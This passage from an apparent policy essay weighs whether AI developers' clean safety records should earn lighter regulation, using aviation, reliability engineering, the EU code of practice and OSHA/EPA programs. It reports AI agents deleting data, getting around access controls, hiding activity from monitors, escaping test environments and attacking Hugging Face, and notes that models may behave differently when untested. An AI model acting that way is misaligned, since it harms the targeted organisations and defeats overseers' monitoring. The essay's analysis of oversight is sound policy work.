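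Developers also publish results from tests they organize themselves. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that testers had made 198,000 attempts to get past its newest filters in 1,700 hours of testing and had found one high-risk vulnerability. That rate, 0.005 per 1,000 attempts, is harder to compare between developers than an engine shutdown rate is between airlines, because an engine-hour is much the same for every airline, whereas an attempt can be a lazy guess or a week's work. A developer could halve its rate by hiring worse testers. A criminal who finds a working jailbreak can also share it with thousands of others, while an engine shutdown usually affects one airplane.

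Security breaches would be very informative if regulators could see them. A thief with a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring, so a theft removes several layers of protection. Thefts should be too rare to provide much data, so a regulator would need to count earlier steps, such as intruders reaching the network that holds the weights. Outsiders seldom hear about these. For example, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023, and the public learned of it from the New York Times more than a year later.

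Counts of misuse have a similar problem. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude models to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few. Anthropic found the campaign because it was looking, so a regulator that rewarded low counts would reward poor detection. The regulator would do better to plant test cases, such as attacks staged by its own staff, and measure what share each developer catches.

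Improper actions by agents include deleting data without permission, getting around access controls and hiding activity from monitors. The 2026 cases are alarming but hard to turn into a rate. A regulator could count the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as one event or as 700, one for each agent. Since the agents acted together, the attack is closer to one independent piece of evidence than to 700. California has mentioned dozens of recent escapes from test environments, but nobody can tell whether that rate is high or low without knowing how many hours the agents ran. Counting serious improper actions per million agent-hours, with outside auditors checking a random sample of logs, would fix much of this problem.

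### Which links to catastrophe are established

The early steps on these paths are well established. Jailbreaks get dangerous answers out of models, and criminals and governments use models in real attacks. The Hugging Face case showed that agents can escape a developer's network and break into another company without anyone telling them to. This evidence doesn't show how often such events would lead to 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. In aviation, the equivalent final step is the other engine stopping during the diversion, and the FAA can calculate the chance of that from millions of hours of data.

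Experts could try to estimate the chance that an AI near miss would have become a catastrophe, as the NRC does for reactors. Suppose they judged that an escaped agent had a 10% chance of reaching a critical system, a 5% chance of then evading its defenders and a 1% chance of then causing a catastrophic loss. The combined probability would be 1 in 20,000. If each figure could be ten times too high or too low, the true probability could be anywhere from 1 in 20 million to 1 in 20.

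The size of the loss is a separate unknown, which insurers could help estimate. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) observe that insurers lack historical data on AI losses, and propose copying an exercise from terrorism insurance. Each year the U.S. Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and insurers have to estimate what it would cost them and the government. The estimated total for one attack on nuclear plants was over $240 billion. The whole terrorism insurance program costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run, so an AI version of the exercise would be cheap. The exercise would estimate how much a given catastrophe might cost, but not how likely a jailbreak or an escape is to lead to one.

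Even without that probability, a regulator can compare a developer's risk over time. If a developer halves its rate of escapes and each escape is as dangerous as before, it has halved its risk from escapes, whatever that risk was. This could justify a modest, reversible step, such as letting the developer run more agents at once, much as airlines earn approval for longer routes in stages. But nobody knows how large the risk was to begin with, so the regulator could not justify dropping a safety test on the ground that the remaining risk is small. The comparison also fails if the developer's next model can do more damage each time it escapes.

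## Whether a record carries over to the next model

A developer has usually replaced the models that produced its clean record by the time that record is worth citing. The argument for relief therefore depends on its third premise, that the risk behind the record carries over to the next models. Credibility formulas treat risk as constant, so they give a clean year from ten years ago the same weight as one from last year.

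### How fast old clean years lose value

Frontier models change quickly. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, according to *The Epoch Brief*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous best, a gain that would have taken about four months at the earlier pace. The pace may be increasing, since METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

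The index measures ability, which is not the same as danger. But suppose a developer's annual risk of causing a catastrophe is multiplied by g each year. Its risk s years ago was then only a fraction g^(−s) of today's. Adding up these fractions over n clean years gives the number of years at today's risk that the record is worth:

(1 − g^(−n)) / ln g

The table applies this to five developers with four clean years each. The last column uses the rule of three.

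| Each developer's annual risk | Value of four clean years, in years at today's risk | Upper bound on each developer's rate today |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every year | 21.6 | 0.03 catastrophes a year |
| Stays the same | 4 | 0.15 |
| Doubles every year | 1.4 | 0.44 |
| Rises tenfold every year | 0.4 | 1.4 |

If risk doubles every year, even a century of clean years is worth less than a year and a half at today's risk.

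The top row, where safeguards improve faster than models become dangerous, favors developers. A developer's old clean years would then be stronger evidence of safety, because it got through them when its risk was higher. There is some evidence that safeguards are improving. For example, British government experts needed much longer to find a universal jailbreak in a newer model. But as long as catastrophes are unlikely, a clean record is consistent with every row of the table, so a developer that wants credit for falling risk needs other evidence that its risk has fallen.

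### What "proven in use" requires

Engineers use the term "proven in use" for the claim that a system is safe because it has worked well so far. The safety standard IEC 61508 accepts this claim only under strict conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) explain in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that the experience must come from an identical system under identical conditions of use. Experience with a slightly different version, or with the same version in a slightly different setting, does not qualify.

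Europe's Ariane 5 rocket shows why the conditions of use matter. Its designers reused the guidance unit from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. But Ariane 5 built up sideways speed faster, and a number in the guidance software became too large for it to handle. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight in June 1996. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) cites this as a famous case of engineers wrongly believing that a new environment was no more demanding than the old one.

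Self-driving cars raise the same problem with every software update. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the tests behind a reliability claim to use the version of the software that the claim covers. Engineers can predict a new version's reliability from the trend across earlier versions, but reliability does not always improve with each update, so every version still needs some road testing.

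A frontier model would rarely meet the IEC 61508 conditions for long. Developers retrain models, connect them to new tools and change their filters, while customers find new uses and attackers find new methods. Even a model with unchanged weights may not be the same system. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that many models perform better with more time to think, so a developer can make a model more capable just by running it for longer.

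The standard may be too strict, though. Salako and colleagues argue that small changes rarely make a system much less reliable, so its past operation becomes only slightly less relevant. It is difficult to estimate how much less relevant it becomes.

### Replacing a system with a better one

Littlewood and colleagues calculated how much an old system's record is worth when another system takes over the same job. They measured reliability as the chance of failing on a single demand, such as a signal to shut down a reactor. Suppose an assessor knows that the old system fails with probability p and has confidence c that the new system is no worse. In the worst case, the new system is only as good as the old one if the assessor is right, and fails every time if the assessor is wrong. Its expected chance of failure is then

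1 − c(1 − p)

If p is 1 in 1,000 and c is 90%, the result is about 10%. Almost all of that comes from the assessor's doubt about the new system, so an even better record for the old system would hardly lower the result.

Testing the new system helps a lot. In the table's examples, the assessor is 99% confident that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands.

| Tests the new system has passed without failing | Worst-case chance of failure if the assessor is 90% confident it is no worse | If the assessor is certain it is no worse |
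|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 0.14% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

The worst case never falls below 1 in 1,000, however many tests the new system passes, because the assessor has not claimed that either system is better than that. It could fall lower if the assessor could also justify some probability that the old system had no faults.

For a catastrophe, a "test" is a period of real operation. Suppose the old models had a 1% annual risk and the regulator is 90% confident that the new model is no worse. The worst-case risk for the new model's first year is 10.9%, and one clean year would reduce the worst-case annual risk to 3.6%. But a developer may replace the model before the year is over, and the regulator has to start again with the next one. If each of five releases has an independent 90% chance of being no worse than the one before, the chance that none is worse is 59%.

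This worst case assumes that a worse model would be certain to cause a catastrophe in its first year, which is very unlikely. But even if "worse" means only ten times as dangerous as the last model, the 10% doubt nearly doubles the estimated annual risk, from 1% to 1.9%.

Littlewood and colleagues show that an insurer would be too optimistic if it started with its estimate for the old model and updated that as the new one built up clean years, even if the new model is certainly no worse. The old model might have been very unreliable and the new one only fairly unreliable. A fairly unreliable model is more likely to pass the tests than a very unreliable one, so passing them is weaker evidence that the new model is good. In one example, the old system's average failure probability is 1 in 1,000. After 100,000 clean tests, ordinary updating gives the new system a failure probability of about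 1 in 112,000, but the worst case is 1 in 38,000, about three times as high.

Other examples show how much the value of an old record can vary:

- In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, 1,000 clean driving scenarios in a car's old setting do the work of about 120 in the new one. At that rate, five clean years with old models would be worth about seven months with a new one, and would lower an estimated risk of 1% a year to 0.994%.
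- In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, an old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor is 80% confident that the new one is safer. The new version still needs 69 million miles of its own to meet the target.
- In Salako and colleagues' calculations, a longer record for the old system can eventually reduce worst-case confidence in the new one. In one case, confidence peaks when the old system has about 460 million clean runs. A longer record suggests that the old system was almost perfect, and the assessor's stated beliefs still allow the new one to be much worse.

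These results come from worst-case methods, so an assessor who knew more about the two systems could often justify a stronger claim. The best support for carrying a record over comes from knowing exactly what changed. Salako and colleagues describe adding an independent safety monitor to a system that otherwise stays the same. Anything that defeats the combined system would also have defeated the old one, so the change is very unlikely to have made things worse. A developer could make this argument after adding a filter to an existing model, but not after training a more capable model, which may be able to cause harm in ways the old one could not.

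### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 had been flying since 1967, and the generation before the MAX had an excellent safety record. The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017 as a change to the existing design, so Boeing did not have to make every part of the airplane meet the latest rules. The FAA also let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically, to make the MAX handle like the earlier planes. Airlines could then move pilots to the MAX without simulator training. Boeing assumed that if MCAS malfunctioned, pilots would recognize a problem familiar from older 737s and respond within seconds.

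The MAX flew passengers for 17 months without a fatal accident. Then one crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, faulty data from a single sensor made MCAS repeatedly push the nose down.

In October 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS, partly because Boeing's documents did not present it as one complete function. The panel also found that the rules for modified airplanes did not adequately address the combined effect of many changes, or how pilots would cope with them. In September 2020 the House transportation committee reported that Boeing had withheld important information from the FAA. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS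 and had judged the result catastrophic.

In the FAA's defense, most of the old record arguably did carry over. The 737's earlier redesigns had gone well, and new software, not the parts Boeing had left alone, led to the crashes. This supports giving credit for parts that stay the same. But the FAA had to know which changes mattered, and it depended on Boeing to tell it.

This kind of credit is also harder to give to an AI model. Boeing could list the parts it had changed, but when a developer trains a new model, all the weights are different, and nobody can identify the part that made the old model safe and show that the new one still has it.

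### Whether the company carries the record

A developer can reply that the record belongs to the company, which stays the same when its models change. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the best support for this argument, although they were writing about whom to regulate and did not propose relief for clean records. They want frontier AI laws to apply to large developers instead of particular models, because companies are an older and more stable target for regulation. They also argue that safety often depends more on the systems and processes around a model than on the model itself.

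For some risks, a company's safety record still has some value after the model is replaced. A company that guards its weights well this year will probably guard the next model's weights with many of the same people and systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that insider threats and careless handling of secret algorithms are also problems of the company.

How much of the record carries over depends on the correlation ρ between a developer's risk with its old models and its risk with the new one. If developers' risks vary as much with the new models as with the old, the credibility of the old record falls from Z to ρZ. In the earlier example where developers differ enormously, five clean years cut the estimated risk by a third. If ρ is 0.5, they cut the estimate for the new model by only a sixth. Nobody knows ρ for AI developers, and it probably differs between risks. It should be higher for theft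 of weights than for a model's ability to help build a weapon.

Companies also change, sometimes faster than their products. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight, and they imagine a developer quietly abolishing an internal safeguard. The possibility of such changes is a good reason to supervise the company, but it also makes past conduct weak evidence unless someone keeps checking that the safeguards are still there.

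The people responsible for safety at an AI company can change quickly, as they have at OpenAI. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI lost three more safety researchers in October 2026, when it fired them for reasons that are disputed. A company can keep its safety practices when people leave, but regulators can't tell from a clean record whether it has.

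Safety policies change too, partly because of competition. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its policy to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. But under such a policy, a developer's future safeguards depend partly on what other companies do, and regulators can't predict that from the developer's own record.

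Policies can also become stricter. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections for its Claude Opus 4 model because it could no longer rule out that the model might help someone make a weapon. This is evidence that the company responds to danger. But Anthropic's earlier record came from less dangerous models with weaker protections, so it provides little evidence of how well the new protections work.

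A regulator can instead examine the company as it is now. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice, lists signs of a healthy risk culture, such as managers acting on internal reports and staff saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. Developers that sign the code have to reassess their safety framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate. A regulator could similarly let evidence about the company expire unless the company renews it.

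### The EU's rule for similar models

The EU code also lets a developer carry evidence from one model to another. A developer gets lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The developer has to make the comparison separately for each systemic risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control.

The reference model has to meet three conditions:

- It has been through the full risk assessment, the developer has found its risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received a report on it. A model already on the market when the chapter came out in July 2025 can qualify without this.
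- The developer knows enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. The code assumes this for a developer's own models.
- Nobody has other reasonable grounds to think that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then pass a comparison with the earlier one. The developer must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause the harm. The new model must score no higher on light benchmarks of general ability and risk-relevant abilities, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. It must also have no known differences in behavior or safeguards that could materially raise the risk. The developer must leave a safety margin for uncertainty.

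| Stage | What the developer can skip if the model qualifies |
|---|---|
| Testing before release | Evaluations by independent outsiders |
| Monitoring after release | Free access for outside evaluators, including to the version with the fewest safeguards |
| Reports to the AI Office | Updates every six months, if the model qualifies for every risk |
| Publication | A public summary of the model report |

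The developer still has to identify the model's risks, run its own tests, protect the weights and report serious incidents. It also has to justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete everything it skipped.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, explains how safety evidence can carry over from a stronger model to a weaker or equal one. Its example is Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, models of different sizes that a company might train and release together. If the company shows that Opus, the reference model, is safe and gives Sonnet similar safeguards, it does not have to repeat all the work for Sonnet. A new model that is clearly more capable than any reference model does not qualify, however long the developer has gone without an incident.

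The rule comes closest to rewarding a clean record in its exception for models already on the market. Such a model can serve as a reference without a full assessment if nobody has good reason to think it unsafe. The experts who drafted the chapter named OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the most advanced models at the time. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable, so the exception now helps mainly with smaller models.

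The condition about "known" differences is a weakness because a developer that tests less will know of fewer. Light benchmarks may also miss a change in how a model behaves when it is not being tested. The safety margin should help with both problems, but the developer makes the comparison itself, and a model that qualifies can skip the outside evaluation most likely to catch a mistake.

It is unclear whether any developer has used the rule, because developers make their case in reports to the AI Office that are not necessarily public, and a model that qualifies does not need a public summary. METR's template for a safety framework, METR (2025), has a section on similarly safe or safer models that companies can follow.

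## Whether the promise of relief makes developers safer

Rewarding a clean record with regulatory relief may be worthwhile if the hope of relief makes developers take more care, even if the record is weak evidence about how safe their next model will be. How much more care they take depends on what they must do to earn the relief and how they can lose it.

### Strict and light groups

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain why American companies mostly obeyed pollution rules even though regulators seldom punished violations. Heyes (2000) reports in *Implementing Environmental Regulation* that Connecticut officials recorded 800 violations in an average year and penalized only 21 of them, with an average penalty of $221.

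Harrington's explanation was that a regulator can sort companies into two groups by their past compliance. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, set out the model:

- In the light group, inspections are rare (probability p₁ in each period) and the fine F₁ is small.
- In the strict group, inspections are more frequent (p₂) and the fine F₂ is larger.
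- A company that an inspector catches violating in the light group moves to the strict group.
- A company that an inspector finds complying in the strict group returns to the light group with probability u.

A company in the strict group does best to comply if its cost of complying, c, is low enough that

c < p₂F₂ + βp₂uD

Here β is the value today of a dollar next period, and D is how much more the company expects to pay over time if it starts in the strict group instead of the light one. The first term is the ordinary expected fine. The second term, which economists call leverage, is the prospect of returning to the light group.

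Cason and Gangadharan tested the model on 114 students, with inspection probabilities of 20% and 50%, fines of 50 and 300, and β of 0.9. The expected fine in the strict group was 150, but because students had a 90% chance of leaving that group after a clean inspection, complying was worthwhile at any cost up to about 350. The threat of staying in the strict group therefore added about 200 to the incentive to comply, more than the expected fine did.

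However, a company with a compliance cost of 200 does best to comply in the strict group and violate in the light one until an inspector catches it. On these numbers, it would spend 69% of its time in the light group, violating throughout. The students behaved similarly but less consistently, violating 89% of the time in the light group and 37% in the strict one. When the chance of return fell to 10%, violations in the strict group rose to 49%.

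The EPA uses a version of this system for air pollution. In a draft of *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2019) describe a Texas oil refinery where a wrongly closed valve caused a leak in 2011. Regulators named the refinery a high priority violator and doubled its fine for another release the next year. It returned to normal scrutiny in 2013 after investing in better pollution controls. Blundell and colleagues (2020) estimated in the published version that ending this escalation would raise pollution damage by 164% if total fines stayed the same.

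Some economists doubt that leverage explains as much as Harrington thought. In *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, Raymond (1999) showed that Harrington's result may not hold if companies differ and the regulator doesn't know their costs. Nyborg and Telle (2006) found in Norwegian data that minor violations were common and serious ones rarer. In *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation*, they attributed the difference to a credible threat of harsh punishment for serious violations.

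Even so, the model fits AI regulation quite well, because California's $1 million fines are small for a frontier developer. But in the model, regulators reward compliance that an inspector has checked, which is different from not having caused a catastrophe. An AI regulator could find out every year whether a developer ran the required tests or protected its weights.

Inspections in Harrington's model also cost a company nothing, so its light group is valuable only to companies that break the rules. Real audits and reviews are expensive, so a careful developer would value relief too. Suppose strict treatment costs a developer $50 million a year more than light treatment, and the experiment's probabilities apply each year. Leaving fines aside, a developer in the light group would then keep up any safeguards that cost less than about $18 million a year, to avoid losing its relief. If the regulator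 cut the chance of inspection in the light group from 20% to 5%, that figure would fall to $4.5 million, and with no inspections it would be zero. Faster review or lower premiums are therefore better rewards than fewer inspections, because the regulator can still discover that a developer no longer deserves them.

### Rewarding the absence of disaster

Suppose instead that a developer earns relief by going five years without a catastrophe, and that taking care halves its annual risk from 1% to 0.5%. Taking care then raises its chance of five clean years from 95.1% to 97.5%, a gain of 2.4 percentage points. If relief were its only reason to take care, the relief would have to be worth about 41 times (1/0.0243) what the care cost over those five years. If the care cost $10 million a year, the relief would have to be worth about $2 billion.

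The table repeats the calculation for other things a developer might have to avoid for five years. In the last row, an inspector has a 20% chance of visiting each year and always recognizes carelessness.

| What the developer must avoid | Chance of success without care | Chance of success with care | Reward needed, as a multiple of the cost of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe (1% a year, or 0.5% with care) | 95.1% | 97.5% | 41 |
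| A motorist's kind of claim (10% a year, or 5%) | 59% | 77% | 5.5 |
| A precursor (50% a year, or 25%) | 3% | 24% | 4.9 |
| A failed inspection (20% a year, or never) | 33% | 100% | 1.5 |

A careless developer would very probably get the reward for avoiding catastrophe anyway, so it has little reason to change.

Developers have reasons to take care besides relief. If a catastrophe would wipe out a company's $20 billion in assets, halving a 1% annual risk of one is worth $100 million a year to the company, so it should already be willing to spend up to that much. If the catastrophe would also cost it five years of relief worth $50 million a year, or $250 million in total, halving the risk is worth another $1.25 million a year. Relief therefore barely changes how much the company should be willing to spend on safety. If the catastrophe would cost $100 billion in all, halving the risk is worth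 $500 million a year to society, and relief does almost nothing to close the gap between that and what it is worth to the company.

This calculation may understate the effect of relief, because managers don't always weigh a 1% risk correctly. An audit bill arrives every year, and a manager might respond more to a visible saving than to a disaster that seems unlikely. But that manager would probably respond even more to a reward that depended on passing an inspection.

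In 1979 the economist Bengt Holmström proved that a contract should depend on a measure if it provides information about a person's effort that the contract's other measures don't. This result is now called the informativeness principle. Rewarding a person based on a measure that adds no such information only exposes them to luck.

The weight a result deserves depends on how much care changes its likelihood. A year without a catastrophe is only 1.005 times as likely with care as without it (99.5% against 99%), while a year without a failed inspection is 1.25 times as likely. Under the informativeness principle, a clean record can count alongside inspections if it reveals something they miss, but it should count for very little. A catastrophe is much better evidence, since care makes it half as likely. That favors a large penalty after a catastrophe over a reward for each clean year, but a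 company can't pay a penalty larger than its assets.

### A contract for large, rare losses

*Large Risks, Limited Liability, and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2010) gives advocates of relief their strongest theoretical support. It works out the best contract between a manager who runs a risky business and the principal the manager works for, who could be an investor, an insurer or society as a whole. Losses arrive at random, at a rate of λ a year if the manager takes care and λ + Δλ otherwise. Skipping care is worth B a year to the manager. The principal bears the losses and sees when they happen, but can't see whether the manager is taking care.

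To make care worthwhile, each loss has to cost the manager at least

B/Δλ

If care costs $10 million a year and lowers the annual risk by half a percentage point, the manager has to lose $2 billion, or 200 times the yearly cost. This is about the same as the reward for five clean years, because both have to overcome the same small difference in risk. The manager has no money to pay a penalty, so the only thing left to lose is the promise of future rewards. The best contract builds up that stake and then protects it:

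1. At first the manager gets no pay. The value of the promised rewards rises as long as no loss happens.
2. After a long enough period without losses, the business grows. If the good record continues, the manager also gets paid. (If growth is cheap enough, it starts immediately.)
3. When a loss happens, the manager's stake falls by B/Δλ and payments stop. More losses also stop the growth.
4. If the remaining stake is too small to lose that much again, the principal shrinks the business.

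Shrinking the business works because a manager has less to gain from carelessness in a smaller one, and so needs a smaller stake to stay careful. For example, if a loss cuts the manager's stake from one and a half times the minimum to half the minimum, the principal halves the business so that the remaining stake is enough.

The waiting periods can be long. Suppose a manager starts with the minimum stake in a business of constant size and has a 0.5% annual risk of a loss. Once the stake doubles, a loss would no longer force the business to shrink. Doubling takes about 13 years if the manager discounts the future at 5% a year, and four and a half years at 15%.

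This is a serious argument for making a developer's privileges depend on its record, even when losses are very rare. But the privileges in the model are growth and pay. The model has no inspections, so a good record can't reduce them. Biais and colleagues note that the right incentives would be easy to design if outsiders could observe how much care the manager takes. The closest equivalent for AI would let a developer with a long clean record train larger models or run more agents, and make it cut back after a loss.

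The right to grow might also be valuable enough to make developers take more care. Relief that saves a developer $50 million a year forever is worth only $1 billion today at a 5% discount rate, half the $2 billion that must be at stake to justify spending even $10 million on care. For a company with billions in revenue, permission to build its next model could be worth much more than that.

### Whether the assumptions hold for AI

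The most important assumption is that everyone survives the loss. In the model, the principal can always pay for the damage, and the relationship continues afterwards with a smaller business. That could be true of an AI incident that does $1 billion of damage, but not of one that kills millions of people or bankrupts the developer, because shrinking the company afterwards would be either far too late or no punishment at all. A contract that allows occasional losses to learn from them is unsuitable for a loss that society can't accept even once.

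The principal also has to see each loss and know who caused it, which isn't possible if nobody traces the damage to a particular AI model. The theoretical model assumes that carelessness raises the risk only while it lasts. But if thieves steal a developer's weights this year and use them in an attack three years later, the developer may already have collected three years of rewards.

Biais and colleagues assume that both sides keep their promises. A regulator would have to keep its promise to shrink a leading AI company after a catastrophe, even if the government relied on the company's models or feared falling behind China. *Profitable Misconduct* (2026) lists political protection of "important" corporations among the reasons penalties often fail to deter them. A developer that expects such protection has less to lose from a catastrophe.

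Finally, in the model, the principal can shrink the business at no extra cost, and smaller businesses cause proportionally smaller losses. A regulator could order a developer to switch off half its computers within a day, but it could not recall stolen copies of the model weights, and halving the developer's customers wouldn't halve the damage from those copies. Biais and colleagues expect their results to hold if the manager's gain from carelessness is not quite proportional to the size of the business, but here the damage itself is far from proportional.

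An advocate of relief could fairly answer that no economic model fits exactly, and that it is still good advice to give a company something valuable that it will lose after a disaster. I would accept this on little evidence if the valuable thing were growth, but it is not a reason to drop the audits that might prevent the disaster.

### Workplaces without routine inspections

American regulators have tried rewarding good companies with lighter oversight. OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, started its Voluntary Protection Programs in 1982. OSHA stops routine inspections of workplaces that join, but still inspects them after a death, a serious injury or a worker's complaint.

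*OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, describes entry rules that require much more than a clean record. An applicant must have had a working safety system for at least a year, with committed managers, regular searches for hazards, procedures for controlling them, and training. It must also have no willful violations in the past three years and an injury rate below its industry's average in at least one of the three most recent years. A team of three to five people then spends about four days at the site checking injury records and interviewing workers. OSHA reviews members of Star, the main program, every three to five years.

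GAO found that OSHA's controls did not ensure that only qualified workplaces took part. In almost 80% of cases, regional offices reviewed a site without first getting the approval they needed to check its injury rates against medical records. Sites could also stay in the program after a death. Between January 2003 and August 2008, 32 workers died at 30 member sites. OSHA put five of these sites on a one-year conditional status, and five others withdrew. Seventeen stayed in until their next scheduled review, including one with three separate deaths. Another site kept its Star status after inspectors cited it for ten violations related to a death, seven of them serious. The remaining three sites were still under investigation.

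Sites with high injury rates were not reliably removed from the program either. In 2007, 12% of participating sites had an average injury or illness rate above their industry's. One had a rate of 10.0, against an industry average of 2.4. The reported rates were also doubtful, because GAO found discrepancies between sites' reports and OSHA's own reviews at 35% of the sites it could check. Some workers said managers used the program's injury targets to discourage reporting.

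OSHA defended the program by saying that members' injury rates were about 50% below their industries' averages. But sites needed low rates to get in, so the difference doesn't show that the program made them safer. OSHA had not compared members with similar workplaces outside the program. It had paid for a Gallup study, but only 34% of members completed the questionnaire and nobody checked their answers.

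Member sites under federal oversight employed roughly half a million people on average over those years, so the 32 deaths amount to about one per 100,000 workers a year, compared with a national rate of about four or five. The sites did different work from the country as a whole, and OSHA may have missed some deaths, but most members were probably safer than average. Some workers also told GAO that the program had got managers to fix hazards the workers had complained about for years.

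OSHA agreed to improve its controls. Its reviewers reported in 2011 that its staff firmly believed the program worked. But when auditors returned for the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013), they found the controls still too weak to keep out sites that no longer qualified. According to Safety+Health's *OSHA's VPP controls are insufficient*, 13% of members had stayed in the program despite above-average injury rates or citations for violations. OSHA's policy let sites with above-average injury rates stay for up to six years.

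The EPA ran a similar program, the National Environmental Performance Track, from 2000 to 2009. Members needed a system for managing their environmental effects, a good compliance record, and commitments to improve beyond what the law required. In return, the EPA gave them low priority for routine inspections and relaxed some reporting rules. Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash, who studied the program for years, found little evidence that members performed better than similar facilities outside it, though supporters pointed to members' voluntary cuts in pollution and water use.

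Both programs gave companies a reason to look good when they applied. OSHA's reviewers could at least inspect a site's safety system directly, whereas a regulator learns less from a developer's years without a catastrophe. After admission, OSHA's program gave members a much weaker incentive, because even a death usually did not end the relief.

### Keeping developers careful after relief

Some workers GAO interviewed worried that sites would let their standards slip once they had OSHA's approval. Harrington's model predicts that companies will do the same once they reach the light group. A developer trying to earn relief has a strong reason to take care, but it loses that reason once it has relief that nobody will take away.

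Biais and colleagues' contract avoids this by paying the manager steadily until the first loss. Relief can work the same way if it arrives a year at a time, as faster reviews or lower premiums do. A permanent exemption gives the developer all the relief at once, so there is nothing left to withdraw.

Choosing how long a developer should wait to regain relief is harder. The table shows the most a developer would spend on safeguards to keep or regain relief. As before, relief is worth $50 million a year, β is 0.9, and inspectors check 20% of developers with relief and 50% of those without it each year.

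| Average wait to regain relief | Developer with relief | Developer without relief |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 years | $18 million a year | $72 million a year |
| 5 years | $32 million a year | $32 million a year |
| 20 years | $32 million a year | $16 million a year |

If developers can regain relief quickly, those without it will spend a lot to get it back, but once they have it they will drop any safeguards that cost more than $18 million a year. A five-year wait makes developers with relief more careful. A longer wait doesn't make them any more careful, because once safeguards cost more than about $32 million a year, a developer does better to skip them until an inspector notices and then never try to regain relief. A longer wait also gives developers without relief less reason to try to get it back.

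More frequent checks would do better than a longer wait. If inspectors also checked half of the developers with relief each year, the $18 million in the top row would rise to about $41 million, provided the relief still saved $50 million in other ways. OSHA, by contrast, tried to save effort by letting two regions review only one or two of the four parts of a site's safety system, but it ended the experiment because the parts depended on each other.

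A regulator also has to withdraw relief quickly for AI, since a developer can release several models in the six years that OSHA let some workplaces stay in its program. The regulator could suspend relief as soon as a developer fails a check, before its next release, and decide later how long the suspension should last.

Suspending relief on thin evidence can penalize companies that complied, because inspectors make mistakes. In 1984, Joseph Greenberg proposed a third group for repeat offenders, who could never return to lighter treatment. This is a powerful threat, but Cason and Gangadharan point out that if inspectors sometimes fail a company that has complied, every company eventually ends up in the third group. The Texas refinery could return to lighter treatment by making repairs that regulators could check, rather than by going a number of years without another leak.

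## How current AI rules and insurers treat a developer's record

No major AI rule or proposal gives a frontier developer lighter duties just because nothing has gone wrong. Most base duties on the company's size or on what its models can do. Where they offer relief, the developer usually has to show that it followed certain rules or satisfy an independent assessor. For example, the EU's provision for similar models depends on comparing a new model with one that a developer has already assessed.

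### Audits under the FRONTIER Act

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would require two kinds of outside check. For the first, a large frontier developer would hire an auditor every year to report whether it had followed its own published safety framework. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The audit would catch a developer that skipped a test it had promised to run, but a developer with a weak framework could pass by following it.

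Very large developers would also need a licensed assessor to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The assessor would have to report at least every six months, and would decide whether to report more often based on how severe the developer's risks are and how they are changing. If new information showed that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, the assessor would have seven days to say so. The Commerce Department could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check the assessor's work or after a substantial change to a model.

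A developer's record could affect how often the assessor reports. An assessor that had been reporting monthly might switch to every six months once the developer had fixed its problems. This relief would be based on independent assessment, and reports would still be due at least every six months. The yearly compliance audit would stay the same however many clean years a developer had.

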